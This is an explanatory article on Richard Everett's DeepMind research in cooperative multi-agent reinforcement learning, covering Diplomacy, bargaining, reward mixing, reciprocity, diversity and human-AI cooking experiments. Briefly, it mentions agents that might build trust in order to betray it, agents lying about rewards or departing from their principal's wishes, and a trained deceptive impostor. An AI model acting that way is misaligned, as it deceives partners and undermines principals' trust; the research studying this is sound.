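# Richard Everett and DeepMind's Research on Cooperative AI

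## What is cooperative AI, and how is Everett connected to it?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers software agents that bargain with one another, assistants that work alongside people, and tools that help groups of people agree. The field draws on machine learning and on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Eight researchers, most of them at the London laboratory DeepMind, set out its research agenda in 2020.

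Richard Everett is an AI researcher who has published from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) lists him as a member of the laboratory's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team. He has co-written papers on how artificial agents negotiate, share resources and work with people. He also co-wrote one on the principles people choose for an AI when they do not know their own position in the group.

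### Learning agents and the games they play

Most of the agents in this research use reinforcement learning. A programmer specifies a numerical reward, such as points in a game. The agent tries actions and shifts its behaviour towards those that earn more reward, without being told which actions are right. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others, so a learning agent needs partners to train with. The easiest partners to obtain are copies of the agent itself. Training against or alongside these copies is called self-play, and the copies improve as the agent does.

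The result of this training depends heavily on how the players' rewards relate. In a two-player game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Game theorists call such games zero-sum. In a game of pure common interest, such as one in which two cooks work for a shared score, whatever helps one player helps the other, and the only difficulty is coordination. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, and their players' interests partly agree and partly clash. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

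Suppose two players, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives A's points and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Two learners that are each rewarded only for their own points are steadily pushed towards mutual defection, the bottom right cell.

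Cooperation can become worthwhile when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose a point in the next round is worth a fraction d of a point now, and B cooperates until A defects, then defects forever. Constant cooperation is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d), to A. Defecting at once gives A 5 points now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good for A whenever d is 1/2 or more. The same four payoffs can therefore lead to cooperation or defection, depending on how much the future counts and whether A understands how B will respond.

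### The 2020 agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) called for AI researchers to put more effort into games of this sort. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. His co-authors Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel worked at DeepMind, and Larson also worked at the University of Waterloo.

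The best-known multi-agent results up to then came from chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are games of pure conflict. Researchers had a good mathematical reason to prefer such games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that secures the best worst-case result is also part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. A computer can find such a strategy efficiently by linear programming. If the two players choose strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. A program can therefore work out sound play in advance without knowing anything about its opponent. These guarantees do not generally hold in mixed-motive games. An agent that has played only zero-sum games has also had no chance to learn to cooperate.

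Dafoe and colleagues also argue that pure conflict is rare. If each player's outcomes are ranked from best to worst, two-player games with two options each fall into 144 types, and the vast majority contain some common interest. With a third player, two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the third. The count of game types is weak evidence about real life, because the types may not occur equally often, and Dafoe and colleagues present their claim about real life as a belief. They also counted citations, sorting papers by keyword, which they call a rough proxy. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

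"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" groups the capabilities that agents need to cooperate into four types: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Small games show why one capability often cannot replace another.

Understanding means adequately accounting for what others will do, believe and want. For example, two researchers might be choosing a problem to work on. One is happy with either problem as long as she has company, while the other strongly prefers the first. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this, she may pick the second, leaving both worse off.

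In other games, cooperation can fail even though everyone knows the payoffs. For example, two hunters each get 1 if they hunt a stag together and 0 if they hunt hares, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. Hunting hares is safe, so a nervous hunter will do it. Communication easily solves this problem. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, the speaker does best by keeping her word.

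Talking helps much less in the dilemma above, because A wants B to cooperate whatever A plans to do. Commitment, the ability to make a promise or threat credible, does help. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates, B chooses between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 1, which removes the dilemma. Gemp and colleagues describe something similar among learning agents. Independent reinforcement learners failed to discover beneficial alliances in simple models of economic competition, but learned to form them once the researchers added a mechanism for contracts between peers.

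Institutions are the rules, norms and authorities that change the game. If a court fined every defector 3 points, a lone defector would keep 2 and two defectors would get −2 each. Each player would then score more by cooperating, whatever the other did. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Dafoe and colleagues cite, conjectures that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of problem.

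Understanding, communication and commitment are mostly skills of a single agent, and fit what Dafoe and colleagues call the individual perspective, which concerns how one agent can reach its goals among others. The planner perspective concerns how to raise the welfare of a whole population, usually through institutions. With self-driving cars, someone taking the individual perspective would build a car that recognises a police officer's wave, or that can credibly promise to clear a lane if another driver lets it in. A planner would consider congestion charges. Each needs some of the other's knowledge. For example, a planner who misjudges what drivers want will set the wrong charge.

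### Where alignment fits

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or ought to want from it. Dafoe and colleagues place it largely outside their field, although it sounds closely related to cooperation. They ask for a precise scope because they fear that "cooperative AI" will otherwise become hard to distinguish from "aligned AI", "trustworthy AI" and similar terms.

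They distinguish two kinds of problem by the principals involved. A principal is the person or organisation an AI agent acts for. A "vertical" problem arises between a principal and its agent. The principal's wishes have priority, and the task is to make the agent share or at least obey them. A "horizontal" problem arises between several principals, all of whose wishes count. Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal problems. It takes the parties' fundamental preferences as given and studies how they can do better together.

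The payoff table shows why solving one problem does not solve the other. Suppose A and B are software assistants negotiating for two companies, and each wants exactly what its company wants. Both assistants are aligned, yet they still end up with 1 each. Now suppose instead that the assistants are very good at finding mutually beneficial deals, but one has misread what its company wants. They will reach a deal that both assistants score highly, but that company may be worse off. More cooperative skill will not fix this, because the error is in the preferences that the analysis took as given.

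In practice, cooperation and alignment overlap. Dafoe and colleagues discuss how machines learn human preferences as part of understanding, but note that the same work is critical for alignment. They also observe that a person and a fully aligned machine have purely common interests, which makes successful alignment an edge case of cooperation. The distinction is still useful for reading Everett's papers. In a game, the experimenter specifies the reward, so agents that earn more points together have solved a horizontal problem, but the experiment does not address how to give a machine the right goals.

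### The Diplomacy paper

Everett's documented link to the agenda is indirect. Dafoe and colleagues thank DeepMind's Multi-Agent team as a group in their acknowledgments, without naming him. Their references include a paper on the board game Diplomacy that lists him tenth of fourteen authors. They cite it as an example of growing work on mixed motives, and again among methods for games in which players communicate through their moves.

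*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) uses the game Diplomacy because its designer built it around the tension between competition and cooperation. Seven players move units around a map of Europe, and whoever holds a majority of the 34 supply centres wins. All units are equally strong, so an attacker often needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them together. If France and Germany each order a unit into Burgundy, neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France wins by two to one, unless Italy attacks Marseilles and cuts the support, which helps Germany keep France out. In the "No-Press" variant, which the paper studies, players cannot talk and must arrange such help through their moves alone.

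For a learning program the obstacle is size. There are between 10^21 and 10^64 legal joint actions per turn. An earlier program, DipNet, learned to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and attempts to improve it by reinforcement learning had failed. Anthony and colleagues also began from imitation, then added a procedure they call Sampled Best Response:

1. Draw a limited set of candidate orders for one player.
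2. Draw B sets of orders that the other six players might plausibly give.
3. For each candidate c, let a neural network v estimate how good the resulting positions s₁ to s_B are for the player, and take the average: Q(c) = (v(s₁) + … + v(s_B)) / B.
4. Play the candidate with the highest Q.

The program plays games against itself with these improved choices, trains its network to predict them, and repeats the process. In the simplest version, the opponents' orders come from the latest network. Two other versions approximate fictitious play, a classic method in which each player responds to the whole history of its opponents' strategies. This helps prevent cycles in which each new strategy beats only the one before it.

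Everett helped to design and implement the evaluation, according to the paper's statement of contributions. The main comparison set one agent of one type against six of another, so an equally strong player would score one seventh, or about 14 per cent. The paper's strongest method scored 19.4 per cent against six copies of DipNet, while a single DipNet scored 0.8 per cent against six of the new agents. In another test, nearly every later version of an agent beat all its earlier versions, so training had improved the agents. They remained easy to exploit, however, and an opponent built to find a finished agent's weaknesses could win 48 per cent of its games against six copies of that agent.

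These tests measure playing strength, not how often two agents helped each other or whether they later betrayed each other. The paper therefore shows that reinforcement learning can handle a mixed-motive game of this size, but leaves open whether the agents learned to cooperate. Anthony and colleagues describe better play as a prerequisite for studying mixed motives, and leave reciprocity, signalling and negotiation to future work. They also foresaw that agents for the version where players can talk might learn to build trust in order to abuse it.

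### The team's own aims

Everett has also shared bylines with five of the agenda's eight authors. Bachrach and Graepel co-wrote the Diplomacy paper with him, and Bachrach, Hughes, Larson and McKee co-wrote the 2022 team overview with him. The agenda's first draft dates from August 2019, ten months before the Diplomacy paper came out, so the two projects seem to have run at the same time.

The overview lists its 27 authors alphabetically apart from the first and last, so Everett's position doesn't indicate his share of the work. It describes a "signature aim" of using deep reinforcement learning to explore multi-agent systems in complex environments. Much of the rest covers game theory with no particular social purpose, including computing equilibria, designing auctions, rating players and analysing football. One of the methods, by Gemp, Everett and others, approximates a Nash equilibrium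 in a game with seven players and 21 actions each, whose full table of payoffs would hold over 12 billion entries. The method is equally useful whether the players are allies or opponents.

Cooperative AI comes up near the end of the paper, in a short section on work for the public good. Gemp and colleagues call cooperation between AI agents and their peers, human or artificial, a key part of their motivation, and mention better traffic flow and pandemic preparedness as possible benefits. They write "we have surveyed" the field's problems, where "we" means the team, and cite the 2020 agenda. Everett is a named author of the paper, which is some evidence that he accepted its account of the team's purposes, but this does not make him an author of the agenda.

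### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Gemp and colleagues also mention an independent body for advancing the agenda. A commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation on 4 May 2021, with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The prospective trustees were Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. The funder, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer's group works on game theory suited to advanced autonomous agents.

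The Cooperative AI Foundation has since expanded beyond grants. According to its *Blog*, it launched a $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind and other partners in June 2026 and announced the appointment of its first chief executive in September. Other 2026 posts cover a new group of PhD fellows, the close of a first African fellowship, a summer school, and a memo on principles and thresholds for governing systems of many agents. The foundation aims to favour research that advances cooperation faster than deception or coercion. Dafoe and colleagues had raised the danger in 2020 that work on cooperation could also advance these.

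Five of the agenda's authors hold positions at the Cooperative AI Foundation, Dafoe and Graepel as trustees and Hughes, Leibo and Larson as advisers. The foundation's *Mission* page does not list Everett among its staff, trustees, advisers or affiliates.

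## What did his papers find about cooperation among artificial agents?

Everett co-authored six further papers from 2020 to 2023 that describe experiments in which every player was a program. The agents were small neural networks that learned a single game from scratch by reinforcement learning and could communicate only through their moves. The Diplomacy paper had measured how well agents win, but in these experiments the researchers studied more directly when selfish learners end up helping one another and what a designer can change to make that more likely.

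### Bargaining over a shared reward

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which players need each other to win a reward but may disagree about how to split it. Each of five players has a weight, which works like a number of votes, and a team needs a combined weight of 15 to win. The weights average about 6, so three players are usually enough. Each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a team and a split. If every member of the proposed team accepts, they receive their shares, everyone else gets nothing, and the game ends. If any member refuses, the game either moves to another round or, with a fixed probability, ends with nothing for anybody.

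The researchers judged the splits against the Shapley value, a standard of fair division from game theory. If players join a team one at a time, the pivotal player is the one whose arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. A player's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. Suppose A has 2 votes, B and C have 1 each, and a team needs 3 to win.

| Order of joining | Pivotal player |
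|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its fair share is 2/3, although it has only half the votes. The other two players get 1/6 each. In a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats and 50 seats are enough to govern, any two parties can form a government, so each party's share is one third. "Fair" means in line with bargaining power, so a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing, however much it needs the reward.

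Each agent learned only from its own reward. After training, most agents' average winnings were close to their Shapley shares. Bachrach and colleagues show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. The fit was weaker when some players were much stronger than others, because strong players won more than weak ones but the split was still more equal than the Shapley value predicts. These unequal games are the better test. When all five players have similar power, every Shapley share is near one fifth, so agents that always split evenly would also match the prediction.

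The agents' networks were large enough to work out which agents were strong, since an even smaller network learned to predict Shapley values accurately from labelled examples. Agents that could see everyone's Shapley value during the game still deviated in the same way. The cause therefore seems to be the bargaining rules, or the difficulty of learning while the other agents are learning too.

Agents can reach such splits without any concern for fairness. The researchers calculated what selfish players would get at a Nash equilibrium in a version of the game with a fixed number of rounds. In one example, two strong players would get 31.5 per cent each and three weak ones 12.4 per cent each, close to their Shapley shares of 30 and 13.3 per cent.

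The trained agents also did better than simple hand-written bots. An agent in a group of five learners won 0.203 of the reward on average. In the same position, a bot that divided rewards by weight won 0.178 and one that used Shapley values won 0.185, so the learners led by about 14 and 10 per cent. The 0.203 figure is slightly puzzling, since five players sharing one reward can't average more than 0.2 each. The bots were also weak opponents, because they refused half of the offers that exactly matched the fair share they had calculated. Bachrach and colleagues accept that better bots might beat their agents, and conclude only that the agents negotiate sensibly without hand-written rules.

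In a second version, the players moved around a grid and formed teams by standing on the same coloured patch. Average winnings were again close to the Shapley shares. But when the strongest player started far from any patch, its share dropped sharply because weaker players had time to reach a deal without it. The Shapley value does not account for this effect because it depends only on which teams can win.

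In their 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues discuss negotiation under communication between parties with mixed motives and treat commitment as a separate problem. The agents in this game don't face the commitment problem, because the game automatically applies any split they accept.

### Changing the game

Where nobody enforces agreements, another option is to change what the players are trying to get. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, with Everett third of seven authors, designed agents that adjust their own rewards. Their aim was to lower the price of anarchy, which compares the worst total that a group can reach at a Nash equilibrium with the best total available to it. In the dilemma from the previous section, the best total is 6 points and the selfish equilibrium gives 2, a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that selfishness costs the group nothing. (The paper works with losses,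 such as minutes of travel, and so divides the equilibrium total by the best one. With points, the fraction is the other way up.)

Suppose that each player in the dilemma now receives the average of both players' points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better for each player, whatever the other does. A less generous mixture would also remove the dilemma, as long as each player gives the other's points more than 40 per cent of the weight. If that weight is w and a player's own points get 1 − w, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5(1 − w), which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once w is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5w, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection once w is above 0.2.

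D3C's agents search for such a mixture without a central planner. Each agent has a set of weights that divide its reward among the group. The weights add up to 1, so mixing moves reward around without creating any. In the reinforcement learning version, each agent learns its weights as follows:

1. Start by keeping 99 per cent of the reward.
2. Nudge the weights in a random direction, and play on with the new weights for a random number of training steps, τ.
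3. Compare the average return during this trial, G, with the earlier average, G₀, by calculating max(0, (G₀ − G)/τ + ε), where ε is a small constant.
4. Move the weights away from the nudge in proportion to the result. If returns rose enough, the result is zero and the weights stay as they are.

The procedure resembles "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player changes its move only after a bad result. Gemp and colleagues derived the procedure from an upper limit on the price of anarchy that agents can estimate near their current strategies. Calculating the exact price of anarchy would require finding the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, which is impractical in most games.

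The researchers tested D3C in five settings. In one, four drivers split evenly between two routes and each take 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens, all four take it and each journey takes 80 minutes. Ordinary learners got stuck at this equilibrium, where the ratio of the average travel time to the best possible average is 80/65, or about 1.23. D3C's drivers stayed close to the best possible average. In a ten-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, D3C lowered the corresponding ratio from 10/9 to 1. It also came close to the best total in a game where two prey must cooperate to escape a predator.

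The other two games were harder to learn. In Coins, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is of the other agent's type, the other agent loses 2. D3C's agents approached the returns of agents trained to maximise the group's total, although they sometimes lapsed into taking each other's coins before cooperating again. In Cleanup, five players eat apples that grow well only if somebody cleans a river. Agents trained for the group's total always settled into three eaters and two cleaners, and the cleaners gave up their own rewards. D3C's agents took turns eating and cleaning, so all of them earned something, and they did better individually and as a group than ordinary selfish learners.

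These gains depend on agents reporting their rewards to each other truthfully. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but agents working for rival companies might have reasons to lie. An agent that changes its own reward also stops pursuing exactly what its principal specified, so the principal would have to agree in advance. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that the mixing preserves the total reward. They cite a theorem that no mechanism that does this can also be fully efficient, worth joining for every individual and stable against selfish behaviour, and they aim to meet these other conditions approximately. In the agenda's terms, D3C resembles an institution because it changes the payoffs, but it has no central authority.

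A planner can also redesign the environment without changing the rewards. Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) tried this in a simulated supply chain in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*. The paper lists Bakker and Everett as equal contributors. Four agents each own a processing centre along a line. Goods arrive at one end, and an agent earns 1 point for each item it processes while standing at its centre. Each time an item is processed, the centre has a 25 per cent chance of breaking down. Two agents must stand in the right places to repair it, so an agent has to leave its own work to help a neighbour.

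The researchers counted how often each agent repaired each other agent's centre and put the counts in a table, C. To measure reciprocity, they split C into a balanced part, S = (C + Cᵀ)/2, and a one-sided part, U = (C − Cᵀ)/2, where Cᵀ swaps the giver and receiver of help. Reciprocity is (‖S‖ − ‖U‖)/(‖S‖ + ‖U‖), where the bars stand for the overall size of each part. For two agents, this equals the smaller number of repairs divided by the larger. If one agent repairs the other's centre eight times and gets four repairs back, their reciprocity is 0.5.

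The agents learned to reciprocate without being specifically rewarded for it. In a typical run, agent 2 first learned to repair agent 1's centre, because it received no goods while that centre was broken. Agent 1 had no such direct reason to help agent 2. But agent 2 gained from these repairs only while its own centre was working, so agent 1 learned to keep agent 2's centre running. Bakker and colleagues checked that this help was conditional by replacing agent 3 with an agent that had never learned to help. Agent 4 then stopped helping the replacement.

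Several of the planner's changes had unexpected effects:

- **Self-repair.** Centres that could mend themselves significantly reduced reciprocity and did not significantly raise the group's reward.
- **Fixed positions.** Agents that always worked at the same centre never learned to help each other. Agents that moved between centres did, although they took longer to learn. The paper compares this with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own position in the group.
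- **Distance.** Moving the centres further apart lowered the group's reward but raised reciprocity, because help became more expensive and agents had more reason to want it returned.

The shape of the chain mattered too. The following results are averages over eight runs.

| Shape of the chain | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total reward | Goods reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
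| Splits after agent 1 | 125.9 | 4.0 | 55.8 | 48.5 | 234.2 | 26.1% |
| Splits after agent 2 | 135.7 | 116.7 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 269.4 | 8.5% |
| Splits after agent 1, rejoins before agent 4 | 119.4 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 198 | 8.4% |

Agents did well when they had a neighbour who needed them. In the chain that splits after agent 1, agents 3 and 4 share a branch and help each other, while agent 2 is alone on the other branch and earns almost nothing. The chain with the highest total reward delivered only about a third as many goods as this one, so a planner would have to decide what to improve before choosing a design. Bakker and colleagues offer the experiment as a demonstration of a method and do not expect these particular conclusions to apply generally.

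### Unfamiliar levels and partners

The benefit of moving between positions suggests that variety in training can help agents cooperate. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied variety in both game levels and co-players. Everett is the last of the four authors and contributed equally with McKee. They used four games:

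- HarvestPatch is a social dilemma in which apples stop regrowing if players pick too many.
- Traffic Navigation rewards eight players for reaching their destinations without colliding.
- Overcooked gives two cooks a shared reward for each soup they deliver.
- Capture the Flag is a contest between two teams of two.

The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 computer-generated levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. More training levels improved performance on new levels in all four games, and after about 1,000 levels the agents did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In Capture the Flag, the agents' Elo rating, a measure of skill best known from chess, rose on new levels from 258 after training on one level to 1,369 after training on 10,000. On a level that all the agents had trained on, however, ratings peaked at 1,245 for agents trained on 100 levels and fell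 to 1,124 for those trained on 10,000.

In HarvestPatch, agents earned the most when they had trained on one level and then joined a group trained on many, and the least when they had trained on many levels and joined a group trained on one. Varied training therefore seemed to benefit an agent's companions more than the agent itself, so selfish players might not choose it.

To vary the co-players, the researchers trained agents in populations of one to eight, or up to sixteen in Capture the Flag. They measured diversity as, roughly, the chance that two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in every game, but this improved performance only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 for an agent trained only with itself to 1,145 for a population of sixteen, and the largest gain came from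 adding the second agent. There was no significant effect in Traffic Navigation or in HarvestPatch, the only social dilemma of the four games. Those two games had only five runs for each population size, compared with 20 in Overcooked, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

One possible explanation is that a larger population of selfish agents contains the wrong sort of variety. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, created partners that differed by design. Everett is fifth of the nine authors. Social value orientation is a term from psychology for how much a person weighs others' rewards against their own. The researchers expressed it as an angle θ. If an agent earns r and the others earn r̄ on average, the agent learns from

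r cos θ + r̄ sin θ.

An agent is selfish at 0°, weighs its own and others' rewards equally at 45°, and considers only others' rewards at 90°. At a negative angle, it gains when others do badly. The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in the previous section. At 60°, mutual cooperation is worth about 4.1 to an agent and defecting against a cooperator only 2.5, so the agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator, whereas a selfish agent would do better by defecting.

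Madhushani and colleagues trained partners at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and these partners behaved differently. They then trained a new, selfish agent against these partners and tested it with strangers, such as a player that copies its opponent's last move. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they used Stag Hunt, Chicken and a five-player game about eating mushrooms. In Chicken, each player does best by driving straight while the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that an agent had the best result of any agent with every stranger, and 0 would mean it had the worst. "No second stage" refers to selfish agents that trained only among themselves.

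| Game | Trained against varied partners | Trained against selfish partners | No second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners gave the best result only in Stag Hunt, and the lead was small given only three training runs. The agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and play safe with defectors. In Chicken it also adapted to its partner, but it yielded too rarely to strangers that cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. In the mushroom game, adding earlier, less skilled versions of the partners helped much more than varying their values. Using earlier versions is a technique from Fictitious Co-Play, which Everett and others had developed for agents that work with people.

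In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partners included cooperators and defectors, but none responded to what the other player did. Defecting is the best reply to both kinds, so the new agent learned to defect against everyone, including strangers who would have returned its cooperation. To learn reciprocity, it would have needed partners who reciprocated. The agents trained against selfish partners also always defected but scored higher, and Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why. The 2023 results support the earlier finding that diversity helps in some games and not in others, and suggest that the kind of diversity matters as well as the amount.

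Adapting to a partner is harder still when the partner hides its aims. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), on which Everett is seventh of ten authors, tests what the 2020 agenda calls understanding. In its game, four crewmates collect fuel while a disguised impostor tries to freeze them. The agents were also trained to predict each player's hidden role. The impostor came to dominate in five of ten training runs, while the crew learned to win by voting the impostor out in three and by finishing their task in two. Without the role-prediction training, the impostor came to dominate in all ten.

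## What did the papers find when people took part?

An agent can play a billion steps of a game in training, far more than a person could, so researchers often train agents with simulated partners and then test whether the agents can work with people. Everett used this approach in two papers he co-wrote, one about a cooking game and one about cooperation in groups. He also co-wrote a study in which people chose the principle an AI assistant should follow.

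### Cooking with a stranger

Self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, works badly when the agent has to cooperate with someone new. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow corridor, where they can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Copies that train together will settle on one habit, say keeping left, and never need the other. The agent then passes its copy perfectly but blocks a person who keeps right. Training a whole population together doesn't reliably help, because agents that share a reward and keep meeting each other tend to pick up the same habits.

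In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tried recording people as they played, training a program to imitate them, and then training an agent alongside the imitator. This works better than self-play, but human data is slow and expensive to collect. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, looked for a way to do without it. Everett is the last of the five authors, and the paper marks him as an equal contributor. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

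1. Train 32 agents separately, each only with copies of itself. They start from different random settings, so they can arrive at different habits.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained beginner, the version that earns about half of the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners that differ in skill as well as in habits.
3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning.
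4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96. They can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

The last step is to look for the agent with the highest expected score, averaged across all 96 partners.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, the shared-reward cooking game that the 2021 diversity paper also used. The cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. One of the five kitchens is ring-shaped, and the cooks block each other unless they walk in the same direction. In another, a wall separates the cooks, so one has to pass tomatoes and dishes to the other.

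The 114 participants, all US residents, each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and earned 10 cents for every dish. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred. The Fictitious Co-Play agent beat every alternative on both the number of dishes and participants' preferences. The table gives t-statistics, which divide a difference by its standard error. Larger values mean the difference is clearer relative to chance variation, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

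| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups delivered | People's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| A population trained together | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Training with an imitation of people | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play without the earlier versions | 14.4 | 3.0 |

Strouse and colleagues describe the preference over all these alternatives as strong, which is generous for the imitation-trained agent, where p was 0.047. That agent also relied on little human data, since its practice partner learned from half of 25 recorded games, or roughly 50 minutes of play at the main study's speed.

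The less skilled partners were essential. In tests with a program that imitated people, removing the earlier versions from training cut average deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7. One likely reason is that people in the study spent most of their time standing still. Finished self-play agents rarely do this, so an agent trained only with them gets little practice at walking around someone. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

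People clearly preferred the imitation-trained agent to the population-trained agent, even though teams with either one delivered similar numbers of soups.

### When the partner wants something else

Fictitious Co-Play assumes that both cooks are trying to earn the same reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, showed what can go wrong when they aren't. In one of their kitchens, the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes take longer to fetch. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make onion soup. If a person prefers tomatoes and starts filling a pot with them, the trained agent may add an onion, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. A larger pool might not help, because every partner would still learn from the same reward.

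Yu and colleagues instead gave many of the practice partners hidden rewards, by putting random weights on events such as picking up a tomato. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch them even when this loses points. The final agent still trains only for the game's score, and it learns to help with tomato soup because that is the best way to score with such a partner.

The difference was largest with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. The new agent scored 277.9 with this partner, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 15.6. Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. In the kitchen with the distant tomatoes, the new agent correctly added to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent never did. When people chose to make onion soup, the two agents scored about the same. The method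 requires a designer to guess in advance which events people might care about.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let 116 participants encourage or discourage two of their partner's actions, putting onions in pots and delivering dishes. Participants rated this partner about 1.6 points more effective and 1.4 points more enjoyable, on a 21-point scale, than one whose settings they couldn't see. These figures adjust for the score, so people weren't just rewarding success. In three of the five kitchens, participants tended to make the partner specialise in one job, even though other settings would have scored as well or better. The study didn't include Fictitious Co-Play, but it suggests that the number of soups delivered doesn't fully measure how good a partner is.

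### Newer methods

Later methods have also scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on recorded games and used it to generate new practice partners, including some whose style lies between those of existing players. They tested nine agents with 80 people in two difficult kitchens. The second kitchen was new and offered both onion and tomato soup. The table gives average scores for four of the agents.

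| Practice partners | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Partners generated from that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Imitation of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from a different simulated pool and human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

These results reverse the earlier ranking, since training with an imitation of people beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens. The comparison is a little unfair, because Liang and colleagues used a pool of 8 agents instead of 32. But when Strouse and colleagues tried a pool of 8, deliveries fell only from 10.6 to 9.1, so pool size probably explains just part of the gap. Fictitious Co-Play showed that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but it now looks doubtful that agents can do without it in harder kitchens.

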